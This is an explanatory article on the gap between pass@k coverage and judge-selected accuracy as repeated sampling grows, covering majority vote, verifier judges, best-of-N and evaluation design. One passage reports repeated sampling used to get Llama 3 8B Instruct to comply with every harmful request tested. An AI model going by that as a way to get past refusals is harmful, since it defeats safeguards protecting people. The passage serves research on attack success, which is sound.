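# The gap between sample coverage and judge-selected accuracy as repeated sampling grows

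## What coverage, selection and the gap are

Repeated sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The user gives the model the same problem many times, with enough randomness that the answers differ, and then keeps one of them. This works because models occasionally solve many of the problems they usually fail. Strong models benefit too. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out at the command line, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 13.0 percentage points more of the tasks with five attempts at each than with one, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solves 20.9 points more. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the benchmark's leaderboard.

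A task counts as solved here when any of the five attempts succeeds. Someone who has to submit a single attempt gets none of the extra points from repeated sampling unless something, often another model, can pick out a successful attempt. The same samples can therefore serve as a test of the model that does the picking.

The generator is the model that writes the answers. Its k answers to one problem form the candidate pool, which stays fixed across the selection methods being compared. Coverage, which most papers write as pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the k. Selected accuracy is the share of problems for which the one answer chosen from the k is correct. The coverage-selection gap is coverage minus selected accuracy, at the same k and on the same pool. An answer key, which the judge never sees, determines which answers are correct.

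Take four arithmetic problems with five candidates each:

| Problem | Answer key | Candidates, in the order drawn | Majority vote | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12, 12, 9, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 5, 5, 7, 5, 8 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 24, 30, 24, 24, 18 | 24 | 18 |
| D | 4 | 6, 2, 6, 3, 6 | 6 | 2 |

At least one of the five candidates is correct for problems A, B and C, so coverage at k = 5 is 75%. The judge picks a correct answer for A and B, so its selected accuracy is 50% and its gap is 25 points. Taking the most common answer is right only for A, so its selected accuracy is 25% and its gap is 50 points. Problem D adds nothing to either gap because none of its five candidates is correct. With only the first candidate in each row, there is nothing to select, so coverage and selected accuracy are both 25% and the gap is zero.

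In symbols, let y<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if candidate j for problem i is correct and 0 if not, and let s(i) be the candidate that the selector picks. Over n problems,

$$\text{coverage}(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\le k}\,y_{ij},\qquad \text{selected accuracy}(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_{i,s(i)}.$$

The difference can't be negative, because it equals the share of problems, like problem C, for which the pool contains a right answer but this judge chooses a wrong one.

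Papers name and measure this gap differently. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as this same difference, for any selection method. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measures what it calls the identifiability gap against the majority vote, so the two papers can report different gaps for the same pool without contradicting each other. The difference between pass@1 and pass@k, which the Terminal-Bench figures give, is a separate quantity that involves no judge and measures how much a perfect choice would add over a single attempt.

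### Ways of choosing

The selector that takes the least compute is majority vote, which uses no judge and picks the most common final answer in the pool. It needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so it can't be used for many tasks. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it on two sets of maths problems but could not use it on a third, CHAMP, because a language model grades the whole written solution there and no final answer is extracted.

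A judge is anything that scores or compares candidates without access to the answer key. One common type is the reward model, a network trained to score answers. Choosing the candidate with the highest score is known as best-of-N. The other common type is a general language model prompted to grade. Researchers who use a prompted judge must decide how to pick one winner from many candidates. Zhou and colleagues had ten candidates per problem and, at that time, no judge that could rank all ten at once. They tried having the judge compare every pair, which took 45 comparisons per problem, and selected the candidate with the most wins. They also tried having the judge give each candidate a whole-number score from 1 to 5, but this produced so many ties that they had to report a minimum, an average and a maximum.

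Selected accuracy depends on the judging procedure as well as the judge. Buvanesh and colleagues kept the judging model fixed and changed only the procedure. Scoring candidates in random groups of four, reshuffled several times, raised peak accuracy on maths and puzzle problems by 2 to 7 points over the better of two other procedures, but made little difference on code.

Some tasks come with a tool that can choose among candidates. An exact checker accepts all correct candidates and no others. The standard example is Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line. If the theorem is stated correctly and Lean accepts the proof, the proof is right. When an exact checker is available at selection time, selected accuracy equals coverage and there is no gap, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that not every mathematical proof is in a form Lean can process. A partial checker tests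 only some of what correctness requires. Unit tests, for example, run a program on a handful of inputs, so a wrong program can pass if it handles those inputs correctly. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found that wrong programs passed the unit tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used coding benchmarks. They also found that when wrong passes are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

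The oracle selector is a hypothetical judge that picks a correct candidate whenever the pool holds one, so its accuracy equals coverage by definition. Even a good judge is not guaranteed to match it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this by constructing tasks in which good candidates are plentiful but the samples look the same whichever candidate is the bad one. A selector with only the samples to work from cannot reliably do better than guessing across all these cases, however many samples it studies. Real judges can also redo a calculation or spot a broken step, but high coverage alone does not show that any judge could have found the right answers.

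### The 2021 and 2024 experiments

Researchers plotted selected accuracy against the number of candidates before the current interest in the gap began. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, and trained judges for it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained each judge on 100 generated solutions per training problem, each labeled by whether it reached the right final answer, to estimate the probability that a new solution was correct.

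With a judge of 6 billion parameters, selected accuracy rose as the pool grew to 400 candidates, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the judge rates highly. They chose a default of 100 candidates, which captured most of the benefit. They also measured coverage, which they called test@N, but only for 1 and 100 candidates, and they plotted it against the length of the generator's training rather than the number of candidates.

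In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) plotted coverage and selected accuracy against the number of samples, using far larger pools. They tested five tasks, two of which were sets of maths word problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with 128 random test problems from each. The others were MiniF2F-MATH, which has maths problems in Lean's formal language, CodeContests, which has competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, which has real bugs from public software projects. On the first four tasks, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each SWE-bench Lite attempt is a session of reading and editing code, so they drew only 250 per problem. These came from a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

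Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Very weak models also improved, with Pythia-160M going from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But coverage does not always rise with more samples. Every Pythia model tested on CodeContests still had zero coverage after 10,000 samples.

For the proof and programming tasks, a proof checker or test suite could choose among the samples, though some test suites had faults. GSM8K and MATH had no such tool, so Brown and colleagues tried three selection methods on their existing sample pools: taking a majority vote, choosing the answer that the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored highest, and taking a majority vote weighted by each sample's reward-model score. At each pool size, they averaged the results over 100 random subsets of the 10,000 samples.

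In the often-quoted results for the smaller Llama model on MATH, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the selector that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap between them widened from about 42 points to 57. On a set of 128 problems, this means that about twenty more problems had at least one correct sample, but the selector answered only roughly one more correctly.

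Brown and colleagues are inconsistent about where the selectors level off. They put it beyond several hundred samples in the abstract, around 100 in the introduction and results section, and before 100 in the caption of the relevant chart. This doesn't affect the main finding, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the number as a stopping point. The MATH results fit the lower figures better, since selected accuracy rose by less than one point after the first 100 samples.

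The size of the gap depends heavily on the problems and the generator, so a gap reported without them is very weak evidence about the selector. Bay and Yearick recomputed the GSM8K curves from the samples that Brown and colleagues had released. With the smaller Llama model, coverage reached 100% and the majority vote levelled off at 87%, a gap of 13 points. With the larger model, the majority vote reached 97% and the gap was 3 points. The selector and the number of samples were the same in both cases.

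These generators are old now and the selectors were simple, but the gap persists with newer models and more elaborate selection. Buvanesh and colleagues tested two newer open models, each choosing among 128 of its own answers to maths, coding and puzzle problems. Their best procedure levelled off 14.3 points below coverage on average, even with repeated rounds of judging. The gap was about 9 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with only eight candidates. The difference between these gaps and the 57 points from 2024 doesn't measure progress in judging, because the pools, problems and generators all differ.

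### Which labels the test needs

The gap is useful for testing a judge because it can be measured with cheap, automatic correctness labels, so no person has to say whether the judge was right about any particular answer. The usual test is to collect human verdicts on pairs of answers and count how often the judge agrees. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tests reward models both ways, with half of its benchmark for each. The human half uses 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. The other half has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single model, and the correctness checks of existing benchmarks mark all 81,760 answers automatically. The paper plots the score of the reward model's pick beside that of the best available answer as the pool grows from 1 to 32 answers.

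The test needs a correct/incorrect mark for every candidate in the pool. For problems with a definite final answer, one answer-key entry per problem is enough to mark all of that problem's candidates. In the MATH experiment, 128 entries were enough to mark 1.28 million candidates for each generator. Coverage does not depend on the judge, so the marks can be reused to test a new judge on an old pool. Brown and colleagues published their pools for this purpose as *Monkey Business*. The release has 127 GSM8K problems instead of 128 because they found one with a wrong answer in the key.

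That missing problem shows that the method depends on the answer key. If the key is wrong, the gap is wrong too. Some tasks have no real answer key. For example, one of the instruction-following sets that Zhou and colleagues use relies on GPT-4 Turbo to decide which of two responses is better. A gap on such a set compares one judge with another, and a large gap may mean only that the judges' preferences differ.

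If a sound answer key exists, an evaluator first draws both curves from one fixed set of pools, then turns the distance between them into a score that allows for how much a perfect choice could have gained. Before attributing the gap to the judge, the evaluator looks for other explanations, such as errors in the key or right answers reached by bad reasoning, which Brown and colleagues looked for by grading a sample of solutions by hand. If these don't explain the gap, the evaluator changes only the judge and checks whether the gap changes. How far to trust the result depends on whether the task has an exact checker, a partial one or none.

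## Why the two curves separate as samples are added

Both curves start from the same value at k = 1. Adding a candidate never lowers coverage, but it improves selected accuracy only if the selector can distinguish new correct answers from new wrong ones, and on a hard problem most new answers are wrong. How much accuracy improves depends on how the selector works, so majority vote, a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, and a judge that picks the highest-scoring answer each have their own accuracy curve.

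### Coverage

Suppose each candidate for a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All k candidates are wrong with probability (1−p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance that at least one is right is

$$\text{coverage}(k)=1-(1-p)^k.$$

At p = 0.05 this gives 5% with one candidate, 40% with ten and 99.4% with a hundred. For any p above zero, coverage of that problem approaches 100% as candidates are added. Treating p as fixed is reasonable when the same model answers the same prompt afresh each time. Bay and Yearick checked this on five separate sessions of 256 answers per problem and found that a problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than it would by chance.

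On a single problem, each extra sample cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same factor, so failure falls exponentially with the number of samples, k. Yet the benchmark curves that Brown and colleagues published follow a power law, which is far slower. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to differences in difficulty between problems. The easy ones stop contributing much to the average failure rate after a few samples, and nearly all the remaining failures then come from problems with a very low chance of success on each sample.

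If problems' success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k samples fail, (1−p)<sup>k</sup>, is 1/(k+1), so coverage is 50% with one sample, 91% with ten and 99% with a hundred. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, one sample would still cover 50%, but ten would already cover 99.9%.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for large k, the uncovered share shrinks like k<sup>−b</sup> when the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p<sup>b−1</sup> near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. An even spread of success rates gives b = 1. When b is smaller, more problems are nearly impossible and coverage rises more slowly. Halving the uncovered share takes 2<sup>1/b</sup> times as many samples, which is twice as many at b = 1 and sixteen times as many at b = 1/4. In their tests of the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, the probability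 that all k samples fail fell exponentially with k on each problem, but its average across problems fell as a power law, as expected.

The power law is common but not universal. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests, where "coverage" is the share of requests that succeed at least once. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, every request succeeded within the sampling budget. There was no tail of nearly impossible requests, and coverage rose faster than any power law. If a benchmark instead includes problems that the model never solves, coverage levels off below 100%.

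Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average accuracy, coverage is highest when all problems are equally hard. Predicting coverage from the average alone therefore overestimates it when difficulty varies. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage at ten samples if all the problems were equally hard. The measured success rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

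### Majority vote

As samples are added, majority vote becomes more likely to pick the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over 11 samples 25% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 2% of the time. Coverage on the same problem rises from 40% with one sample to 99.6% with 11 and almost 100% with 101.

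The correct answer can win a vote without a majority. If it appears in 30% of samples and the errors scatter over many different answers, each below 30%, a large enough vote will select it. As samples are added, the vote's accuracy on each problem therefore tends to one or zero (ties aside), and its accuracy over a benchmark tends to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling.

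In a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 256 samples per problem. Coverage reached 0.88, while the accuracy of voting for the most common answer levelled off at 0.45 after about 64 samples. On 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but gave some other answer more often. Only 20% of the problems had more than half of their samples correct, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer led without a majority.

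An averaged vote curve can be flat while accuracy on individual problems is changing a lot. As k grows, the vote becomes more reliable on some problems and settles on a wrong answer on others. The average rises or falls depending on the mix of these problems, and it can peak at a moderate k and then decline.

The modal ceiling doesn't limit a selector that uses more than answer frequency. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small network to choose among the runs of AI search agents based on the documents each run had retrieved. With only 8 runs, it came within 0.4 points of a majority vote over 64 runs on one set of question-answering pools.

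### A judge that accepts or rejects

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each candidate separately. The system submits one of the accepted candidates at random and fails if there are none. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case, and the derivation for a single generator is short.

Let t be the judge's true acceptance rate on the problem and f its false acceptance rate. A new candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1−p). The judge therefore accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

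$$s=tp+f(1-p).$$

The chance that the judge accepts at least one of k candidates is 1−(1−s)<sup>k</sup>. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the judge accepted. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{selected accuracy}(k)=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right).$$

As k grows, the bracket approaches one and selected accuracy approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) sets up the same calculation for a reward model that outputs only yes or no.

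The table applies the formula to a judge that accepts 90% of correct candidates.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard problem, p = 0.05** | | | | |
| Coverage | 0.050 | 0.401 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Selected accuracy, false acceptance 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Selected accuracy, false acceptance 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.354 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| **Easier problem, p = 0.5** | | | | |
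| Coverage | 0.500 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Selected accuracy, false acceptance 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

On the hard problem, the judge with a 10% false acceptance rate accepts 14% of all candidates. About two thirds of those it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers are much more common than right ones. Iyengar's proof uses the fact that picking an accepted candidate at random is equivalent to shuffling the pool and taking the first one the judge accepts. That first acceptance comes after about seven candidates on average, and the rest of the pool doesn't make it more likely to be right, so more samples help only when the judge has not yet accepted anything.

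The judge in this example accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones whether the pool holds one candidate or a hundred, yet the gap grows from half a point to 67 points. A judge with a fixed error rate produces a widening gap when coverage keeps rising but precision does not, so the widening does not show that the judge gets worse as the pool grows.

The same judge has a ceiling of 0.9 on the easier problem but 0.321 on the hard one, because a smaller share of the hard problem's candidates are right. This is one reason the gap depends so heavily on the generator and the problems.

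With a fixed judge, the gap grows with every added candidate if the judge accepts at least as many candidates as are correct (s ≥ p), as in every row of the table. A strict judge that rejects many correct answers can accept fewer candidates than are correct (s < p). The gap may then narrow at large k, because selected accuracy is still rising after coverage has flattened.

When k is small, false acceptances have little effect on accuracy. Iyengar shows that they lower it by at most k times the average false acceptance rate, so with a rate of 1% and five candidates, the loss is at most five percentage points. A small gap at k = 5 is therefore weak evidence that the judge would do well with a hundred candidates.

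The two hard-problem judges in the table have the same selected accuracy at k = 1, but they differ by 10 points at k = 10 and by 50 points at k = 100.

#### From one problem to a benchmark

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so to get the curve for a benchmark, an evaluator has to calculate each problem's curve and then average them. Putting average rates into the formula gives the wrong answer. If half the problems are like the hard one in the table and half are like the easier one, the judge with 10% false acceptance has an overall ceiling of (0.321 + 0.900)/2 = 0.61. Putting the average success rate of 0.275 into the formula gives 0.77 instead.

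Averaging over problems also affects how quickly the curve flattens. If the judge has a sizeable false acceptance rate on every problem, selected accuracy approaches its ceiling exponentially fast. If the rate is close to zero on some problems, it can approach much more slowly, because wrong candidates rarely end the search on those problems and later samples can still raise accuracy. The averaged curve can then rise slowly for a long time without clearly levelling off.

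A 10% false acceptance rate is an optimistic assumption for a prompted judge. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500 answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. With those rates, the ceiling would be 0.65 on a problem with p = 0.5 and 0.09 on one with p = 0.05. These ceilings are only illustrations because the rates are averages over many problems, but they show how little a lenient judge can help on hard problems.

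The formula counts a pool with no accepted candidate as a failure, so selected accuracy in the table starts at 0.045. It would start at 0.050 if the system submitted a random rejected candidate instead, but the difference would disappear as k grew. The formula also assumes that candidates are independent and that the judge's verdict on one doesn't depend on the others. A judge that compares candidates violates the last assumption, so its accuracy could change with the size of the pool.

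### Strictness and the ROC curve

The precision ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by t/f. On the hard problem the odds start at 1 to 19, and with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 they rise to 9 to 19, a probability of 0.321.

A judge that already accepts most correct answers has little to gain from accepting more of them. Raising t, the rate at which it accepts correct answers, from 0.9 to its maximum of 1 would lift the ceiling only from 0.321 to 0.345. Cutting f, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, from 0.1 to 0.01 would lift the ceiling from 0.321 to 0.83. When a large pool contains mostly wrong answers, the accuracy of selection therefore depends mainly on how rarely the judge accepts a wrong one.

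The difference t − f, known as Youden's index, is a common measure of how well a yes-or-no test works. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to express how far an imperfect judge falls short of perfect selection. In the notation here, the paper's result for a judge that accepts or rejects implies that the ceiling exceeds single-sample accuracy by p(1−p)(t−f)/s. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, t − f = 0 and the ceiling equals single-sample accuracy.

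The index alone doesn't determine the ceiling, because the ceiling also depends on s. A judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and one with rates of 0.81 and 0.01 both have an index of 0.8, but on the hard problem their ceilings are 0.32 and 0.81.

Many judges produce a score, and the user sets the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the strictest thresholds near the origin. The ratio t/f is the slope of the line from the origin to the point for the chosen threshold. For most judges, this slope increases as the threshold rises, so a stricter threshold gives a higher ceiling. It also makes acceptances rarer, so getting near that ceiling takes more samples.

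The best threshold therefore depends on k. Iyengar tested this on a software agent's attempts to fix real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judge estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With a single attempt per bug, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes when there were no other attempts to use instead. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. If an evaluator sets the threshold at one pool size and uses it for the whole curve, low accuracy may be due to the threshold as much as to the judge.

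### A judge that picks the highest score

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate instead of applying a fixed threshold, so as the pool grows, the winning score gets closer to the highest the judge ever gives. In the limit, selected accuracy is the share of correct answers among the highest-scored candidates, however the judge ranks the rest.

For a judge that gives whole-number scores, let R<sub>b</sub> be the share of candidates that score b or lower, and c<sub>b</sub> the share of correct ones among those that score exactly b. The best score in a pool of k is b with probability R<sub>b</sub><sup>k</sup> − R<sub>b−1</sub><sup>k</sup>. With ties broken at random, Iyengar's formula for selected accuracy is

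$$\sum_b\left(R_b^{\,k}-R_{b-1}^{\,k}\right)c_b.$$

At large k only the term for the top score is left.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit from the judge's ROC curve. It proves that on a given problem, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on p and the shape of that curve. The improvement from one candidate to two depends on the area under the curve, which is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The limit depends only on the curve's slope at the origin, which replaces t/f in the odds formula. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the limit is one.

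A judge can separate typical right answers from typical wrong ones well and do well at k = 2, but still have a low accuracy limit as k grows because a few wrong answers get its highest scores. A judge that does poorly at k = 2 can also have a high limit if its highest scores go to right answers.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions and having Qwen3 and Llama models score them. Accuracy predicted from the ROC curves closely matched simulated best-of-N accuracy. They estimated the curves from the same answers they used in the simulation, so the match supports the formula but does not show how well it would forecast new samples. On one question, accuracy was almost identical across judges with up to three candidates but differed with more. Across the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good judges at small budgets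 and differed only at larger ones.

Predictions of a judge's limiting accuracy from small pools can be arbitrarily bad. If the limit is below one, then for any pool size there are provably two other possible judges with almost the same accuracy up to that size, one with limit zero and the other with limit one. Fitting curves to small pools cannot rule these out without some knowledge of the top of the score range.

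That is a worst case, and forecasts can still be useful. Iyengar fitted both the success formula and a power law to 32 samples per problem and used them to predict selected accuracy for pools of up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated accept-or-reject judge, the average error was 1.9 points for the formula and 7.6 for the power law, whose predictions kept rising after the real curve had flattened. For best-of-N on the software bugs, where the forecasts were shorter and based on smaller samples, the power law had the lower error, 1.6 points against 3.3. Forecasting best-of-N from score distributions depends on the highest scores, and a small sample contains few of them.

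It isn't obvious in advance whether choosing the top score beats choosing at random among accepted candidates. In the software-bug experiment, with at least two attempts, choosing the top score did better than every fixed threshold Iyengar tried. Iyengar also used the combined score that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built from many weak judges. Picking the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for accepting or rejecting with language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, against 46% to 49% with one judge call per candidate. The MATH-500 and GPQA comparisons change both the judge and the selection rule, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule.

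### When selected accuracy falls

For the accept-or-reject judge above, selected accuracy never falls as k grows. With best-of-N it can. Suppose a judge gives scores from 1 to 3 on a problem with p = 0.3, as follows:

| Score | Share of candidates | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% |
| 1 | 69% | 8.4% |

A score of 2 is good evidence that an answer is right. A score of 3 is rare and usually goes to a wrong answer that happens to have the features the judge scores highest. Selected accuracy is 0.30 with one candidate and peaks at 0.73 with about ten, when the best score in the pool is usually a 2. With a hundred candidates, the pool contains a 3 more often than not, and accuracy drops to 0.42. It eventually falls to 0.20, which is worse than taking a single answer without a judge.

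The judge's scoring does not change with k here either. Accuracy falls because the answers the judge scores highest are less likely to be correct than some it scores lower. Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N accuracy can fall only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold is relaxed. In the example, the curve gets steeper when the threshold is relaxed from 3 to 2.

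Cobbe and colleagues blamed the fall in their experiment on wrong solutions that the judge rates highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers a reason for such high scores: large pools contain unusual kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, so the model scores them using misleading cues.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that on a hard problem with a fixed number of good candidates, adding bad ones can only make a bad winner more likely. That is true, but it isn't enough to make judge-selected accuracy fall, because new samples also bring new correct candidates. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that these at least make up for the new wrong ones whenever the ROC curve is concave.

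In experiments, the quality of judge-selected answers has either peaked and then fallen or levelled off as samples were added. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, used tiny programs built from six integer operations and scored each by the share of eight test cases it got right. Their judge was a simple regression on which operations a program contained. The average score of the programs it picked peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, barely above the 0.08 for a single random program. Picking programs by running them reached 0.83. In a much larger space of programs, the average score of a similar judge's picks levelled off and did not fall.

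Reddy and Karmakar also analysed a model in which the judge's score and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution. In this model, quality keeps rising with k, though more slowly than with a perfect judge, so this kind of random noise does not explain a decline. A decline requires the judge to make systematic errors on the answers it scores highest.

A fall can also be too small to mean much. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a vision-language model to pick the best of up to 32 generated images for each of 398 prompts. The overall curve was still rising at 32 images, but the curve for one category of prompts peaked at 20 and was 0.6 points lower at 32. Even if that category had included all 398 prompts, a 0.6-point drop would amount to fewer than three prompts.

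While coverage is still climbing, the gap widens whether selected accuracy has levelled off or is falling, so the two cases can look alike on a plot. They are easier to tell apart once coverage has flattened. If selected accuracy has levelled off, the gap then stays constant. If it is falling, the gap keeps growing even though the extra samples solve no new problems, and the user would have done better to stop sampling when selected accuracy peaked.

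## Building the test and drawing the two curves

The data for the test fit in one table with a row for each candidate. Each row gives the problem, the model that wrote the candidate, a correct or incorrect mark from the answer key, and a score from each judge. Drawing the curves from this table only requires counting. The evaluator's earlier decisions can spoil the result, including which problems to use, how to sample candidates, and what to do when the judge names no clear winner.

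### Choosing the problems

A problem tests the judge only if its pool holds both right and wrong answers, because otherwise the judge's choice can't affect the result. Benchmarks contain many problems for which the sampled answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. On 84 of the 128 GSM8K problems that Brown and colleagues used, the smaller Llama model was right at least 75% of the time. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) sampled answers to 100 maths, science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On 58 of them, the generator was right at least 98% of the time or wrong at least 98% of the time.

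The useful problems are those that the generator solves sometimes. The evaluator can find them by drawing a few pilot samples per problem, and then draw a fresh pool of samples for the test. Choosing problems using the test pool would distort the coverage curve. If the evaluator kept only problems with at least one correct candidate in that pool, coverage at the full pool size would be 100% for any generator.

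Filtering also changes the size of the gap. Suppose a judge misses a right answer on 10 of 100 problems, a gap of 10 points. If the evaluator drops 58 problems on which the judge's choice could not affect the result, the same 10 misses become a gap of 24 points. A report should therefore give the filter and the number of problems along with the percentage.

A judge may have seen the test's answers in training, even if the answer key is kept out of its prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the 164 programming problems of HumanEval by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the programming site Codeforces. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a recent judge may have seen its solutions in training too. A judge that remembers the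 answers will show a small gap on the test but may do much worse on new problems.

### Drawing the pool

The evaluator samples N candidates for each problem, marks all of them, and has every judge score the same N. The evaluator then looks at subsets of size k from this pool to find out what would have happened with k candidates.

In an early example, Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per HumanEval problem from Codex-S. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With all 100, an oracle selector would have solved 77.5%, and picking the program with the highest mean log-probability (roughly, the one whose tokens were most likely on average under the model) solved 44.5%. For a related model, they found that picking by summed log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random, while picking by the mean from the same samples did better than random, so the difference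 must come from the scoring.

Sharing a pool also makes comparisons between judges much more precise. Suppose one judge picks a correct answer on 64 of 128 problems and another on 70, and their results differ on only ten problems, with the second judge right on eight of those and the first on two. The difference of 4.7 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points when the evaluator compares the judges problem by problem, but the standard error would be about 6.2 points if each judge had its own 128 problems.

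#### How many candidates, and at what temperature

N should be well above the largest k on the plot. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported coverage only up to k = 100. At k = N there is only one subset, so each problem contributes a zero or a one. Selected accuracy becomes sensitive to a single candidate well before that. The highest-scoring candidate in the pool appears in k/N of all subsets and is selected every time, so at k = N/2 it determines half of the problem's estimate.

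Most of this sampling is for the coverage curve. Sarkar and Baichoo used data released by Saad-Falcon and colleagues to compute selected-accuracy curves for 185 pairings of a judge with a set of answers. The median curve came within about three points of its best value by k = 10, and 174 of the 185 curves did so by k = 64.

The sampling temperature, which sets how much the answers vary, has to stay the same for the whole pool. Chen and colleagues found that a higher temperature gives better coverage when k is large. For one small model, the best setting was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. They therefore plotted coverage at the best temperature for each k. That is reasonable for describing a generator, but it can't serve as the upper curve here because it combines results from different temperatures, while the judge chooses from a pool sampled at one temperature.

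#### Independent samples

Using random subsets makes sense only if the candidates are interchangeable. If the generator sees its earlier answers and revises them, the tenth candidate is not like the first, and a random subset is not a set of answers a user could have obtained. Sarkar and Baichoo show that an evaluator can still draw valid curves by repeating the whole sequence of attempts several times and treating each sequence as one observation.

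Independence is worth checking even when answers come from separate requests. In their MMLU-Pro study, Sarkar and Baichoo sampled answers from a commercial model, gpt-6-luna, eight to a request. Within a question, the correctness of answers from the same request had a correlation of 0.005, so they behaved like independent draws. The model could have changed during sampling, which took two days, and its interface reported no dated version. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore compared accuracy between batches and found an average difference of 0.2 points.

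#### One generator or several

If the candidates come from several models, a judge can do well by recognising the better model, without checking whether the answers are correct. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 20%, and the pool holds equal numbers of candidates from each. A judge that always picks the first model's style scores 80%, compared with 50% for a random pick.

Something like this can happen with real reward models. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a large and a small Llama model. For 16 of 19 reward models, the large model's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19. The reward models had scored the large model's answers higher, whether they were right or wrong.

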